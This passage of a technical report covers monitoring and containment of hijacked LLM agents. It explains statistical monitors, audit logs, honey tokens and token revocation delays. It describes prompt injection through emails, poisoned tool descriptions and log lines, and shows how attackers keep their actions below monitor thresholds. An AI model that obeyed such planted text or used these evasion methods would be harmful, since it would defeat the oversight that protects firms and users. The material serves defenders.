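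Lowering the threshold to get earlier alarms is less worthwhile than it appears from the table, because people have to check the false alarms. If each of the 500 daily false alarms took 20 minutes, the team would need about 21 people working full time just to check them. An alarm that comes half an hour earlier but waits an hour in a queue is checked half an hour later than one that gets immediate attention.

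Five false alarms a day can also far outnumber the real ones. If the fleet suffers one hijacking a month, the team sees about 150 false alarms for each true one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same problem with trained detectors. One of their detectors scored 0.879 on a common measure of how well it separates hijacked sessions from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of those would be hijacked. The share of alerts that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

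Abbasi and colleagues' detectors and the one in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) score each session once, after it has finished. They can still limit a theft that continues over many sessions, but they cannot interrupt an attack that destroys 100 targets in seven minutes. CUSUM, by contrast, can raise an alarm partway through a session.

### Where the assumptions fail

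Researchers have applied CUSUM to several problems with language models. For example, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when generated text becomes unfounded, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to detect hostile prompts. The formula is harder to rely on for agents with delegated credentials.

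CUSUM requires the defender to know how a hijacked agent will behave, but the attacker chooses that. Suppose the firm tunes its monitor for an agent that sends outside mail in 22% of its actions, and the attacker keeps the rate to 2.7%. Each action then changes the running total by 0.027 × 3.09 − 0.973 × 0.24, or about −0.15 on average. The total keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm goes off only by chance. The same happens at any rate below about 7%. Tuning the monitor for 2.7% would catch both attackers, but the 22% attacker would get about 67 actions before the alarm instead of 28. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should discard a stored memory, notes that earlier analyses of wrongly tuned rules generally assume that the total still rises after the change.

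A monitor can instead check for many possible attacks at once. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes how he extended the theory to a family of changed distributions. The delay for each is nearly the same as if the defender had known that distribution in advance. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, tested a related idea on simulated banking agents, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current total. Without monitoring, the attacker caused 12.00 security violations per 24 tasks. A monitor tuned for one rate of violations reduced this to 4.71, and one that averaged over many rates reduced it to 3.81. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack.

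Part of the improvement came from agents doing fewer tasks, because an alarm stopped an agent permanently. With the averaging monitor, agents carried out only about 12 of their 24 tasks, and violations per task performed fell from 0.50 to 0.31. Singh's monitor also received a reliable record of whether each task had ended in a violation. A firm with an invoice agent has no such record and would have to infer violations from the agent's actions.

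Normal behaviour is not fixed either. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built CUSUM alarms for agents that loop, drift off their goals or work from corrupted data, mostly with no attacker involved. Alarms calibrated on one model went off in 75% of healthy runs on another model with the same task and tools. Recalibrating on the new model largely restored their ability to rank failed runs above healthy ones. Changing the model can also make alarms miss drifts. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 deliberate drifts in one other model and 1 of 18 in another. A firm that changes its agent's model or adds tools may therefore lose its chosen g and not notice until it gets too many alarms, or none when it needs one.

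The derivation also treats each action as independent of the one before, but agents work through tasks in sequence. If the accounts employee asks her agent to write to 20 new suppliers, it will send 20 outside messages in a row. CUSUM would count each message as new evidence and raise the alarm at the fifth, although all 20 follow from a single legitimate request. Requests like this would make false alarms far more frequent than one per million actions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the probability of each action given what came before, which requires a much more detailed model of normal work.

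Many failures are also too short for evidence to build up. In a set of agent runs collected by other researchers, Dubey found that 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, and the monitor caught none of these. A hijacked mail agent might need only two actions, a search and a bulk forward. A single action can trigger a threshold of 13.8 only if it is a million times more likely to come from a hijacked agent than from a normal one. A call to a planted fake tool that no legitimate task requires may come close to that ratio. *AgentShield* (2026) reports no false alarms from such traps in 485 normal runs, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about one in 160 runs.

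An attacker may also deliberately imitate normal work. Ramtin and colleagues analyse an attacker who knows g and makes D shrink in proportion to 1/g. The detection delay then grows in proportion to g rather than its logarithm, so detecting him takes about as long as it takes for a false alarm to occur. Each of his actions does less harm, but under the researchers' model of damage, his total harm before detection is greatest at about this level of imitation.

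In the invoice example, with g at one million and a monitor tuned exactly to the attacker, the detailed formulas give about five stolen messages before the alarm if outside mail makes up 22% of the agent's actions, and about 14 if it makes up 2.7%. The attacker's best choice yields about 75 stolen messages over some 230,000 actions, which would take more than seven months for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day.

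## What monitoring can and cannot see

Keeping a running total of suspicious actions requires a record of them, and no single record covers everything an agent does. Microsoft's sign-in service logs when the invoice agent obtains a token, and Microsoft Graph logs the requests the agent makes with it. The program that runs the agent can save the emails the agent fetched and the commands the model produced. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator may be able to save that text too.

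| Record | Misuse it can reveal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and token logs | A copied credential used from a new place or in a new way | About two minutes after the event in one staged example | A hijacked agent that signs in as usual |
| Calls to cloud services | New secrets, mass deletions, unusual reads | After the service has processed and delivered the entry | What prompted the call |
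| Tool calls and inputs | Planted instructions, commands unrelated to the task | While the agent runs, if its program keeps them | A credential used outside the agent |
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated grounds for an odd action | Before the action, if the operator can read it | Anything the model leaves out |

### Sign-in and token logs

Sign-in logs work best against a thief who uses a copied credential on his own computer. Graeber points out that an agent's network address and client software should vary much less than a person's, so an unfamiliar address is stronger evidence of trouble for an agent than for an employee who travels. Microsoft explains in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) that attackers who run ARTEX often change their addresses. Changing addresses defeats a list of known bad addresses, but it does little against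 a rule that accepts only the agent's own server. That rule would not stop a hijacked agent or a thief who works from the agent's server.

Graeber staged an incident in which an agent identity added a secret to a blueprint it did not belong to. The raw records from that incident show roughly how late these logs can be.

| Time on 7 May 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:39:27 | The agent's own blueprint signs in with a client secret |
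| 17:39:28 | The agent identity receives its token |
| 17:41:15 | Later timestamp on the record of the agent's sign-in |
| 17:41:25 | The agent asks Microsoft Graph to add a secret to the other blueprint |
| 17:41:44 | Later timestamp on the record of the blueprint's sign-in |
| 17:42:24 | The audit log records the new secret |

Each sign-in record has the time of the sign-in and a later time, which is probably when Microsoft generated the record. If so, the delay was 107 seconds for the agent and 136 seconds for the blueprint. An alert on the blueprint's sign-in could not have gone off until 19 seconds after the agent requested the new secret, and delivery to a monitoring system would have taken more time. (Graeber writes that the agent signed in 56 seconds before the audit entry, but the timestamps are 2 minutes and 56 seconds apart.) One staged event doesn't establish a normal delay, but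 two minutes is a large part of the seven minutes in which Storm-3168 made more than 100 deletion attempts.

### Datadog's client-secret alert

Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes a ready-made rule that detects when an agent hosted on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry signs in with a client secret, which is a long-lived password. These agents should instead use a certificate or a federated credential, a short-lived proof of identity from another system that Microsoft trusts. Neither method exposes a password that someone could paste into a public repository. The agent's designers did not intend it to sign in with a client secret, so an attacker may have added the secret.

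Datadog's rule checks one field in sign-ins by service principals, the credential type, and raises an alert if the value is "clientSecret". Datadog then advises the analyst to confirm that the identity belongs to an agent the firm currently runs, that the agent normally uses that application and resource, and that the address and country match where the agent should be. If someone has compromised the agent, the firm should replace or remove the secret.

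Graeber's records show that the rule would have raised an alert in the staged incident only if it covered blueprints as well as agent identities. The blueprint signs in first, then uses the token it receives to request a second token for the agent. The blueprint's record therefore contained "clientSecret", while the agent's record, one second later, contained "federatedIdentityCredential". A rule limited to agent identities would have the same gap in Datadog Security Labs' account-recovery scenario, where the attacker adds his secret to the blueprint and never gives one to the agent.

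A developer testing a new agent is a likely source of false alarms. Secrets are quicker to set up than certificates, and Graeber accepts them on a production blueprint for temporary tests. In the staged incident, the blueprint that signed in with a secret was named "Dev Agent Identity Blueprint - NOT FOR PROD", so an analyst could reasonably have closed the alert as a test. A firm that excluded development blueprints to reduce noise would never have received the alert. Keeping the alert and checking what the resulting token did next would be safer. In this case, the token added a secret to a production blueprint.

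A rule that flags sign-ins by unapproved methods can't detect a thief who has copied the agent's certificate and private key, because he signs in by the approved method. It also can't detect a thief who has copied an access token, because he can use the token until it expires without signing in. The rule can miss a hijacked agent too, because an attacker can hijack an agent without changing how it signs in.

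### Calls to cloud services

Once an agent has a token, the services it calls can record what it does. The audit entry in Graeber's example lists the blueprint's secrets before and after the change, so an investigator can identify the new secret and search for any sign-in that used it. But the entry has no IP address and no field that links it directly to a request in the other logs. The Graph log does have the address, but the investigator has to find the matching request by comparing times and the agent's ID. Graeber warns that such matching will always be prone to error. It would be even harder if one agent had made several similar changes in the same minute.

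The Graph log and the sign-in log share a token identifier, so an investigator can start from one suspicious sign-in and list every Graph request made with the token it produced. After a theft, the firm needs to know what the thief reached as well as how they got in.

Some services keep no detailed record unless the customer turns on logging. Azure Key Vault customers must do this for each vault, though a firm can use a policy to turn it on everywhere. Logging has to be on before the intrusion. Microsoft says that without it, customers will often struggle to tell which secrets an intruder accessed. Barracuda had the same problem because its logs had gaps.

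Intruders check for gaps in logging. In November 2025, someone used stolen keys to enter a company's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud, and gained administrator rights in under ten minutes. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that the intruder checked whether logging of AI model calls was on before using any models. According to @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026), this logging was off, and the intruder then called nine models. Sysdig, which investigated, could still identify the models, but the missing log would have held the prompts and responses.

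The same intruder spread his activity over 19 identities, so a rule applied to each identity separately would have covered only fragments of it. He also tried to use roles in nonexistent accounts, with numbers such as 123456789012, which is easy to detect in logs. Sysdig takes this as a sign that a language model had invented the numbers. Requests for such accounts have little legitimate use, so an alert on them should produce few false alarms, though it would help only against careless attackers.

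A cloud log also can't reveal much about data that leaves through an approved service, as it did in Darktrace's laboratory test.

### The agent's tool calls and inputs

The program that runs an agent passes every command from the model to a tool, so it can record each command before carrying it out. It can also record the tool's reply and any email or file the model reads. These records are much closer to the cause of a hijacking than a cloud log, and a monitor can act on them quickly. Li and colleagues' monitor typically needed less than a second.

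For monitoring, the arguments of a tool call matter more than the tool's name. When Microsoft's researchers made Claude Code disclose a key, the agent used its ordinary file-reading tool, so a log that recorded only "read file" would have looked normal. If the log had included the file's path, a rule could have flagged the attempt to read a running process's environment variables, which few coding tasks require. Such a rule would not help with the invoice agent, because its planted instruction leads it to open and forward ordinary messages.

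A complete list of an agent's actions doesn't show whether it took each one to serve the user or because of planted text. Li proposes labeling every piece of text with its source as it enters the model's input, and keeping the labels with the record. An investigator could then see that the search for "bank details" came just after an email from an outside address and that nothing in the employee's request called for it. This order of events makes injection likely but doesn't prove it, because a model processing an invoice may search for bank details without being told to.

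Tool descriptions belong in the record too, because a model reads them before it uses a tool. In August 2026, an attacker tried to write false tool definitions to one of Amazon's decoy servers for the Model Context Protocol. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that the definitions contained hidden instructions to send credentials to an outside server, and the sentence "Do not show this message to the user". No agent loaded them, and the attacker seems to have been testing the method. A firm that keeps a copy of each approved description could detect a change like this before its agents read the new text.

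Tool records have drawbacks that sign-in logs do not. A complete record of the invoice agent's inputs would duplicate much of the employee's mailbox, and a thief might want that copy as much as the original. A coding agent's records can also disappear with the temporary machine it runs on unless the firm sends them elsewhere. And if an attacker copies the agent's token and uses it from his own computer, the agent's program will not record what he does.

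### Written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning could show which text prompted a command. If the invoice agent wrote that it was searching for bank details because a supplier's email said the finance department needed copies, a reader would find the injection from that sentence. The agent writes its reasoning before making the tool call, so a monitor could check it before allowing the call. However, an operator who rents a model may receive only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing.

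Ordinary-looking reasoning is weak evidence that an agent is behaving properly. In the *APEX-Harm* tests, Claude Opus 5 treated a planted note as part of its assignment. A model that makes this mistake can honestly write that it is following the instructions in the workspace, and a monitor could mistake that for diligence. A model's explanation of its choice may also omit the influence of a planted instruction.

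Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes how Amazon accidentally obtained the notes of an attacker's agents, which defenders can rarely read. Amazon's decoys imitated services that provide access to language models, and agents running ARTEX sent them requests that contained the agents' working memory. The operation began on 3 October 2026, and Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. The operators had told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached all of them. Any agent's account of its own work, including a defender's agent's, needs checking against the logs of the services it used.

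### Bursts of requests

A burst detector counts the requests from one source or credential over a short period and raises an alarm when the count is well above normal. Better versions also count failed requests and distinct kinds of request, because an intruder exploring a system tries many things that do not work.

Microsoft considers bursts of traffic the most reliable sign of ARTEX, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). These bursts occur because several agents try variants of the same technique in parallel, and when one succeeds, the framework immediately sends more agents to the next stage. By default, ARTEX does nothing to hide this traffic. @IT adds that two of ARTEX's standard identifying strings, beginning "artex-enrich/" and "norma/", sometimes remain in its web requests. Finding one is a strong clue, but an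 operator can change them, so their absence is only weak evidence that ARTEX wasn't used.

A burst detector's effectiveness depends on the period over which it counts actions. Another of Amazon's decoys recorded an attacker's agent taking 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, an average of only seven or eight a minute. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, and the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the agent changed its strategy. A rule based on the ten-minute average could miss this agent, while a rule triggered by several actions within a second or two would probably detect it. Both rules might have missed Storm-3168's discovery phase, which averaged one successful operation every three minutes for 15.5 hours.

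Detection also depends on how requests are grouped and who can see them. A detector that groups requests by network address can miss an attacker who changes addresses, so a firm should also group them by credential. In the ConnectWise attack, the burst of more than 200 sign-ins used only four application credentials but was spread over many customers. Each customer may have seen only a few of the sign-ins, and the pattern would have been clear mainly to Microsoft or ConnectWise.

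The method is much weaker against a hijacked agent. Suppose the invoice agent normally makes 120 requests in a minute when it opens the morning's mail and saves the attachments. If planted text makes it run one search and forward 40 messages in a minute, it makes 41 requests, about a third of its normal peak. An alarm set low enough to catch this would go off every morning. Counting only messages to outside addresses would work better, but the attacker could tell the agent to send one message an hour, or to put the contents of all 40 in a single email.

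The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that attackers' current agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", and warns that later ones may be built for stealth. An attacker who has found a valuable credential would lose little by slowing down if, as at Barracuda, nobody notices the intrusion for days.

### Honey tokens

A honey token avoids the question of what is normal, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. A firm could set one up for its agents as follows:

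1. An administrator creates a credential that looks real, such as a cloud key, but gives access to nothing of value.
2. She plants it where an intruder would search and, as the NCSC advises in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, no legitimate user would go. An old configuration file on the agent's server is one possibility.
3. She uses a different token in each place and records where each one is.
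4. An intruder finds the token and tries it. The service that issued it recognises the attempt and raises an alarm.
5. The token's identity tells the firm which file the intruder read, and the attempt may reveal his network address.
6. The firm replaces the real credentials stored in the same place, since the intruder has probably read those too.

Amazon's decoy server shows how quickly the fourth step can happen. It offered tools that the attacker's agent could not have known from public documentation. Within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, the agent had correctly used the one that handed out fake cloud credentials, and it tested the credentials within ten seconds. An alarm at that moment would have come more than 12 minutes before the attack ended. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) says Amazon has only moderate confidence that the agent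 was autonomous. That uncertainty doesn't affect detection, because a honey token would raise the same alarm for a human thief.

That is one case, on a server built to attract attackers. Across Amazon's decoys, the median time before first contact with a new sensor fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds. These figures describe decoys that anyone on the internet can find. An intruder can find a fake key on an internal server only after getting in and looking there, which could take months or never happen.

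According to @IT, Microsoft also found that decoys and honey tokens reduced attack traffic and detected attacks with high precision, but the article gives no figures. The reduction is plausible because an agent that follows false leads uses up time and model calls. The NCSC hopes to use up an attacker's "attempt budget" in the same way. Microsoft's list includes false evidence of success, which can make an agent stop before it has reached its goal.

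A honey token raises an alert only when someone tries to use it. In GitGuardian's test, the model driving ARTEX found most of the planted credentials but declined to use them, so honey tokens in their place would have produced no alert. A cautious human thief could also avoid an alert by reading a whole folder of keys and using only the one he recognises as real. False alarms are possible too, for example when a developer runs a scanner that checks whether leaked keys still work, but the firm can usually trace these to the scanner.

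The most important gap concerns an agent that misuses only the access it already has. When the invoice agent follows a planted instruction to forward messages about bank details, it uses its own mailbox token and needs no other credential. A fake password in the mailbox wouldn't help unless the agent, or whoever received the stolen messages, tried to use it. A honey token could catch a hijacked agent told to look for more access, or an agent with no attacker behind it that tries any key it can find to finish its job.

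### Comparison with the assigned task

A monitor that compares each action with the assigned task addresses this gap, but it needs a record of the task, which most systems do not keep. Li argues that investigators cannot reconstruct a task after an incident from accounting logs, file permissions and lists of approved network addresses unless the agent's program wrote the task down and linked later actions to it.

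For the invoice agent, a usable record would contain the employee's request and when it was made, the folders the agent may read and write, the addresses it may email, and a task number attached to every tool call. If the agent passes work to a currency-conversion agent, that agent's tool calls need the same task number. Otherwise, a theft split between the two agents would appear as several unrelated events.

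Suppose the record permits the agent to read the inbox, save attachments in the invoice folder and send acknowledgements to known suppliers. Forwarding a message to an unknown address would clearly break these limits, but reading a message about bank details would not, since invoices contain them. If the attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox, an email to him would go to a permitted address, and the monitor would have to detect that it was not an acknowledgement.

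A monitor can use a program to compare an address with a list quickly and consistently. Whether an email counts as an acknowledgement depends on its meaning, which a person or another language model has to judge. Two judges can disagree about the same behaviour, as the language model and the automatic check did in *INFUSE*. A model that reads the hostile email to judge it may also follow the instructions inside. Showing the model only the task and the proposed action would reduce this risk, but it may then lack context it needs.

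Some tasks have no clear boundary. Li asks how a researcher should define the limits of exploratory work, where each step depends on what the last one found. A narrow definition will trigger alarms whenever the work takes a useful new direction, while a broad one will let an attacker act within the limits unnoticed. If an employee tells her agent to "sort out the supplier problem", the monitor has almost nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

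The published accuracy of monitors varies widely. Li and colleagues' monitor missed no class of attack and raised no false alarms, but the test was small and run by the monitor's designers. Abbasi and colleagues' results imply that their detector catches about 75% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags about 19% of harmless ones. At that rate, a company that ran 5,000 harmless sessions a day would get more than 950 false alerts daily.

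Both results date from 2026 and may not apply to an agent that runs on a newer model. False alarms can become far more common when the model changes, as happened with Dubey's alarms, so a firm should measure them again on its own agent and tasks after each change.

### Who or what acted

After an alarm, an investigator has to establish which identity acted, whether a person or an agent was using it, and what caused the action. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly tell their agents' actions from their people's. Nobody tested them on real log entries, and the true share could be higher because a firm may not discover that its logs are unclear until it has to use them.

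The result is believable, since many agents work through a developer's token or a key they share with other agents. Even when an agent has its own identity, the logs may not show that it is an agent. Microsoft's audit log mislabelled Graeber's agent, so he had to look up its identity in Microsoft's directory, where the object type showed that it was an agent. A firm can automate this lookup for every alert, but the lookup won't reveal an agent that is using a person's account.

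In December 2026, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). These identities would distinguish the invoice agent from the employee and from the agent's currency-conversion helper, and would let a burst detector or a task monitor learn what is normal for each of them.

Even when an agent has a separate identity, the cloud logs don't show why it acted. Graeber ends his investigation with that question. The agent could have followed a planted instruction, an attacker could have taken over its owner's account, or a thief could have used the blueprint's secret. All three can leave the same log entry. The agent's own records can help distinguish them, because a prompt injection should leave hostile text in the agent's inputs, while a thief with the secret leaves no corresponding session.

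It can also be difficult to tell an attacker's agent from a script. Amazon argues that an autonomous agent was operating on its decoy because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have mistyped something in 94 actions. It also argues that a fixed script could have matched the pace but could not have called tools its author had never seen. The argument against a script is stronger than the one against a person, since a person could have directed a model at intervals, for instance during the pauses of 30 to 68 seconds. For the victim, identifying the type of attacker affects what to expect next more than what to do immediately, because the stolen credential is equally dangerous in either case.

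### AI-assisted triage

The NCSC and its partner agencies warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). A language model can help people decide which alerts to handle first by reading the logs around each one, putting the events in order and suggesting an explanation within minutes. Amazon already uses models to look for anomalies in data that includes almost two billion daily interactions with its decoys, and automatically turns the new attack techniques the models find into detection rules.

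A triage model can reduce the number of alerts a security team has to read, but it can also dismiss real ones. Of the 203 alerts that Abbasi and colleagues' detector raises in 1,000 sessions, about 15, or 7%, are real. If a triage model correctly dismissed 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed 10% of the real ones, about 32 alerts would remain, and roughly 42% of them would be real. The share of hijacked sessions that reach a person would fall from 75% to about 68%. The 90% and 10% are assumptions, and a firm can estimate its own rates by having people check a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

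A triage model is limited to what the logs contain, and Graeber says no amount of AI can make up for logs that lack a direct link between related events. If two entries are connected only by falling in the same minute, the model has to guess whether they are related, as a person would, and its fluent account of the incident may hide the guess. The model also reads text that attackers may have written. Li treats job logs as a route for hijacking agents that repair failed jobs, and an agent that investigates alerts can be attacked the same way. For example, an attacker could insert a log line instructing the model to classify the incident as a test. Permission to close alerts or change accounts would make a triage agent worth hijacking.

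Hosted models may refuse to analyse attack evidence during an investigation, as Hugging Face's investigators found. A firm can check for this in advance by giving its chosen model the logs and malicious code from an old incident. Running a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face ended up doing, also avoids sending an outside company logs that may contain working credentials.

The NCSC is cautious about letting such systems act without a person. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders can't copy attackers' use of agents because they risk breaking the systems they protect. A defender who disables the wrong account may stop the payroll, while an attacker loses little if his agent makes a mistake. The agency recommends that firms start by automating the lowest-risk actions, which often means advising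 a person instead of changing a system directly. Chismon also wants better ways to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is safe, for example by using AI to analyse traffic logs and find every route clients use to connect. Until a firm has such proof, triage can help an analyst understand an alert faster, but the attacker's access keeps working while she decides whether to cut it off.

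## How access is withdrawn and how long that takes

The time to contain runs from when a defender recognises misuse until the misused access no longer works anywhere. An analyst who decides that an alarm about the invoice agent is real can stop the agent's program within seconds. But ending every copy of its access can take more than an hour, because Microsoft's services may keep accepting a token after an administrator has disabled its account.

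### From the alarm to the last check

A full containment has six steps:

1. Stop the agent's process, after copying its records if it runs on a temporary machine.
2. Revoke its refresh tokens, so that nobody can exchange them for new access tokens.
3. Invalidate the access tokens already in circulation, or wait for them to expire.
4. Replace the secret that the agent's server uses to identify itself, and every other key the agent could read.
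5. Remove any credentials and permissions that the intruder added.
6. Find the helper agents, queued jobs and scheduled tasks that got their access from the agent, and withdraw that too.

Stopping an agent's process is enough only if its credentials never left its server and it had no work under way elsewhere. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from the Drift chat agent to get into more than 700 organisations in August 2025. Many of the tokens were months old. The attackers used them directly, so switching off the chat agent would not have kept them out. Kolhe, who works on agent products at the identity company Okta, adds that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived secrets.

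For a person's account, Microsoft (2026) advises administrators to disable the account, revoke its sessions and, if necessary, disable the user's devices. If the analyst doesn't want to lock the accounts employee out of her work, revoking only the employee's sessions will still cancel the agent's refresh token, though she will have to sign in to her other applications again. Microsoft also lets the owner of a service principal invalidate refresh tokens without being an administrator, which could save time at night.

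An analyst can easily remove the secrets an intruder has added too early. If he still holds a working access token with permission to add secrets, he can add another secret after she has finished, so she needs to check again once the last old token has expired. The secrets that the ConnectWise attackers added would have worked until 2028 if nobody had removed them.

The firm may also have to warn outsiders that it has revoked the agent's authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a firm that has presented an agent as authorised remains bound at common law to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. If the invoice agent could place orders, a supplier might be able to hold the firm to an order the agent placed after the firm had revoked its authority.

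### Why a revoked token can keep working

Each Microsoft access token contains its own permissions and expiry time, digitally signed by the issuer. When the invoice agent asks for a message, the mail service checks the token's signature, permissions and expiry time without contacting the sign-in service. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, reports that disabling an account and revoking its refresh tokens prevents an attacker from getting new access tokens, but the attacker can still use an existing one for up to 90 minutes.

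Shorter token lifetimes would narrow this gap, but if tokens lasted ten minutes, every client would have to fetch a new one six times an hour, and an outage at the sign-in service would soon stop them all. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

A service can instead check each token with its issuer, which OAuth calls introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, but every request requires an extra network exchange. Microsoft considers that overhead too high and does not offer introspection. OAuth also has a standard command for revoking a token, but it notifies only the issuer, so it has no effect on services that don't check with the issuer.

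In an event-based system, the issuer notifies services when something happens to an account, and they stop accepting its tokens before they expire. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging these notices, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers those about access. Microsoft based its continuous access evaluation system on this profile and made the system generally available in January 2022. For people's accounts, the events include disabling or deleting the account, changing its password and revoking all its refresh tokens. Services also report back when a token arrives from a different network address.

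*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares these methods in a simulation of an agent that made 100 requests per time step. After revocation, the agent made 6,000 unauthorised requests with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with delayed checks on use, and 500 when revocation notices took five steps to arrive. A credential that needed renewal after every 50 requests allowed at most 50, and would do so however fast the agent made requests. These results follow from the simulation's settings, so they illustrate how the methods scale but are weak evidence of how long a real service takes to withdraw access.

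### Where event-based revocation applies

ERNW tested Microsoft's system by requesting tokens for hundreds of the company's services and checking them for a marker that the service supports the system. Of the 740 tokens ERNW could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. These included tokens for Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, so the system covers more than 4.5% of an office worker's daily activity. Key Vault, Azure Storage and Resource Manager (which customers use to create and delete cloud resources) showed no sign of support.

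Even at a supported service, the client decides whether to request an access token that events can cancel. ERNW saw Microsoft's own programs request ordinary ones. Anyone who steals a refresh token that is not tied to a device can also request an ordinary access token, which works until it expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) searched a month of sign-ins in the author's small tenant and found 38 with cancellable tokens, none of them for Exchange.

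ERNW also staged each event three times on each of the four main services and measured how long the old token kept working. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the user's tokens. Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Blocking a network location took effect at once in every run, while automatically flagging a user as high risk often took two to five minutes because Microsoft had to calculate the risk first. These timings are rough because there were so few runs, and they all concern people's accounts.

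Coverage of application accounts is much narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, events can cancel an application's token only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in. The system covers service principals for a firm's line-of-business applications but not managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft manages. Microsoft does not say whether it covers agent identities. The events that can cancel a token are the service principal being disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk. An administrator can trigger a high-risk finding by marking the application as compromised, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). The application can then lose access within minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026).

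A policy can also block any application that Microsoft considers risky, but only if the application is registered in the firm's own tenant and used only there. Such a policy would not have covered the applications in the ConnectWise attack, because a vendor had supplied them to many customers. The vendor could deactivate such an application, which stops it from obtaining new tokens in any tenant. Existing tokens keep working until they expire on their normal schedule, according to the notice in cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Entra*.

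| Way of ending access | Delay | People's accounts | Application accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of an ordinary Microsoft token | Up to 90 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry of an extended token | Up to 28 hours | At some services | ERNW did not test them |
| Check with the issuer | Until the next request | Microsoft does not offer it | Microsoft does not offer it |
| Event, at SharePoint or Teams | Usually 10 to 40 seconds | Yes | No |
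| Event, at Exchange | Up to 5 minutes | Yes | No |
| Event, at Microsoft Graph | Seconds to several minutes | Yes | Some, if the developer opts in |
| Deactivating an application | Existing tokens run to expiry | Blocks sign-ins to that application | Yes |

Microsoft allows the 28-hour tokens because it expects certain events, rather than expiry, to end access when necessary. An action that is not on the list of events does not end access early. ERNW notes that the list omits removing a user from a role or group and withdrawing consent to an application. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 supported services issued extended tokens. A firm can return to the standard lifetime by setting any sign-in frequency in its access policy.

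### An alarm after one minute

Suppose a thief has copied the invoice agent's refresh token and the server secret needed to use it. An alarm sounds one minute after he starts reading the mailbox, and the firm responds at once.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The thief reads his first message |
| 09:01 | The alarm sounds; the firm stops the agent, revokes the employee's refresh tokens and replaces the server's secret |
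| Seconds to several minutes later | Microsoft Graph rejects the thief's access token, if events can cancel it |
| 10:31 | An ordinary access token expires, if he obtained it just before 09:01 and it lasts 90 minutes |
| After 10:31 | The analyst checks once more for credentials that the thief added |

At one message a minute, the thief gets about six messages if Graph rejects his token after five minutes, and 91 if he holds an ordinary token. If the analyst needs 20 minutes to decide, the thief can keep renewing his token until 09:21, and his last ordinary token works until 10:51. If the firm had only withdrawn the employee's consent, an extended token might have worked until 13:01 the next day.

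The same response would have done little to stop Storm-3168's seven minutes of deletions. The attacker used an application account, and such deletions go through Resource Manager, where Microsoft does not offer event-based revocation for applications. If an alarm had gone off at 09:01, the token could still have worked until 10:31, and the attacker would have gone through all 100 targets by 09:07. The firm would have had to remove the account's role or apply locks to the resources, like those that saved some of the victim's data.

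### Agents that keep running after their supervisor stops

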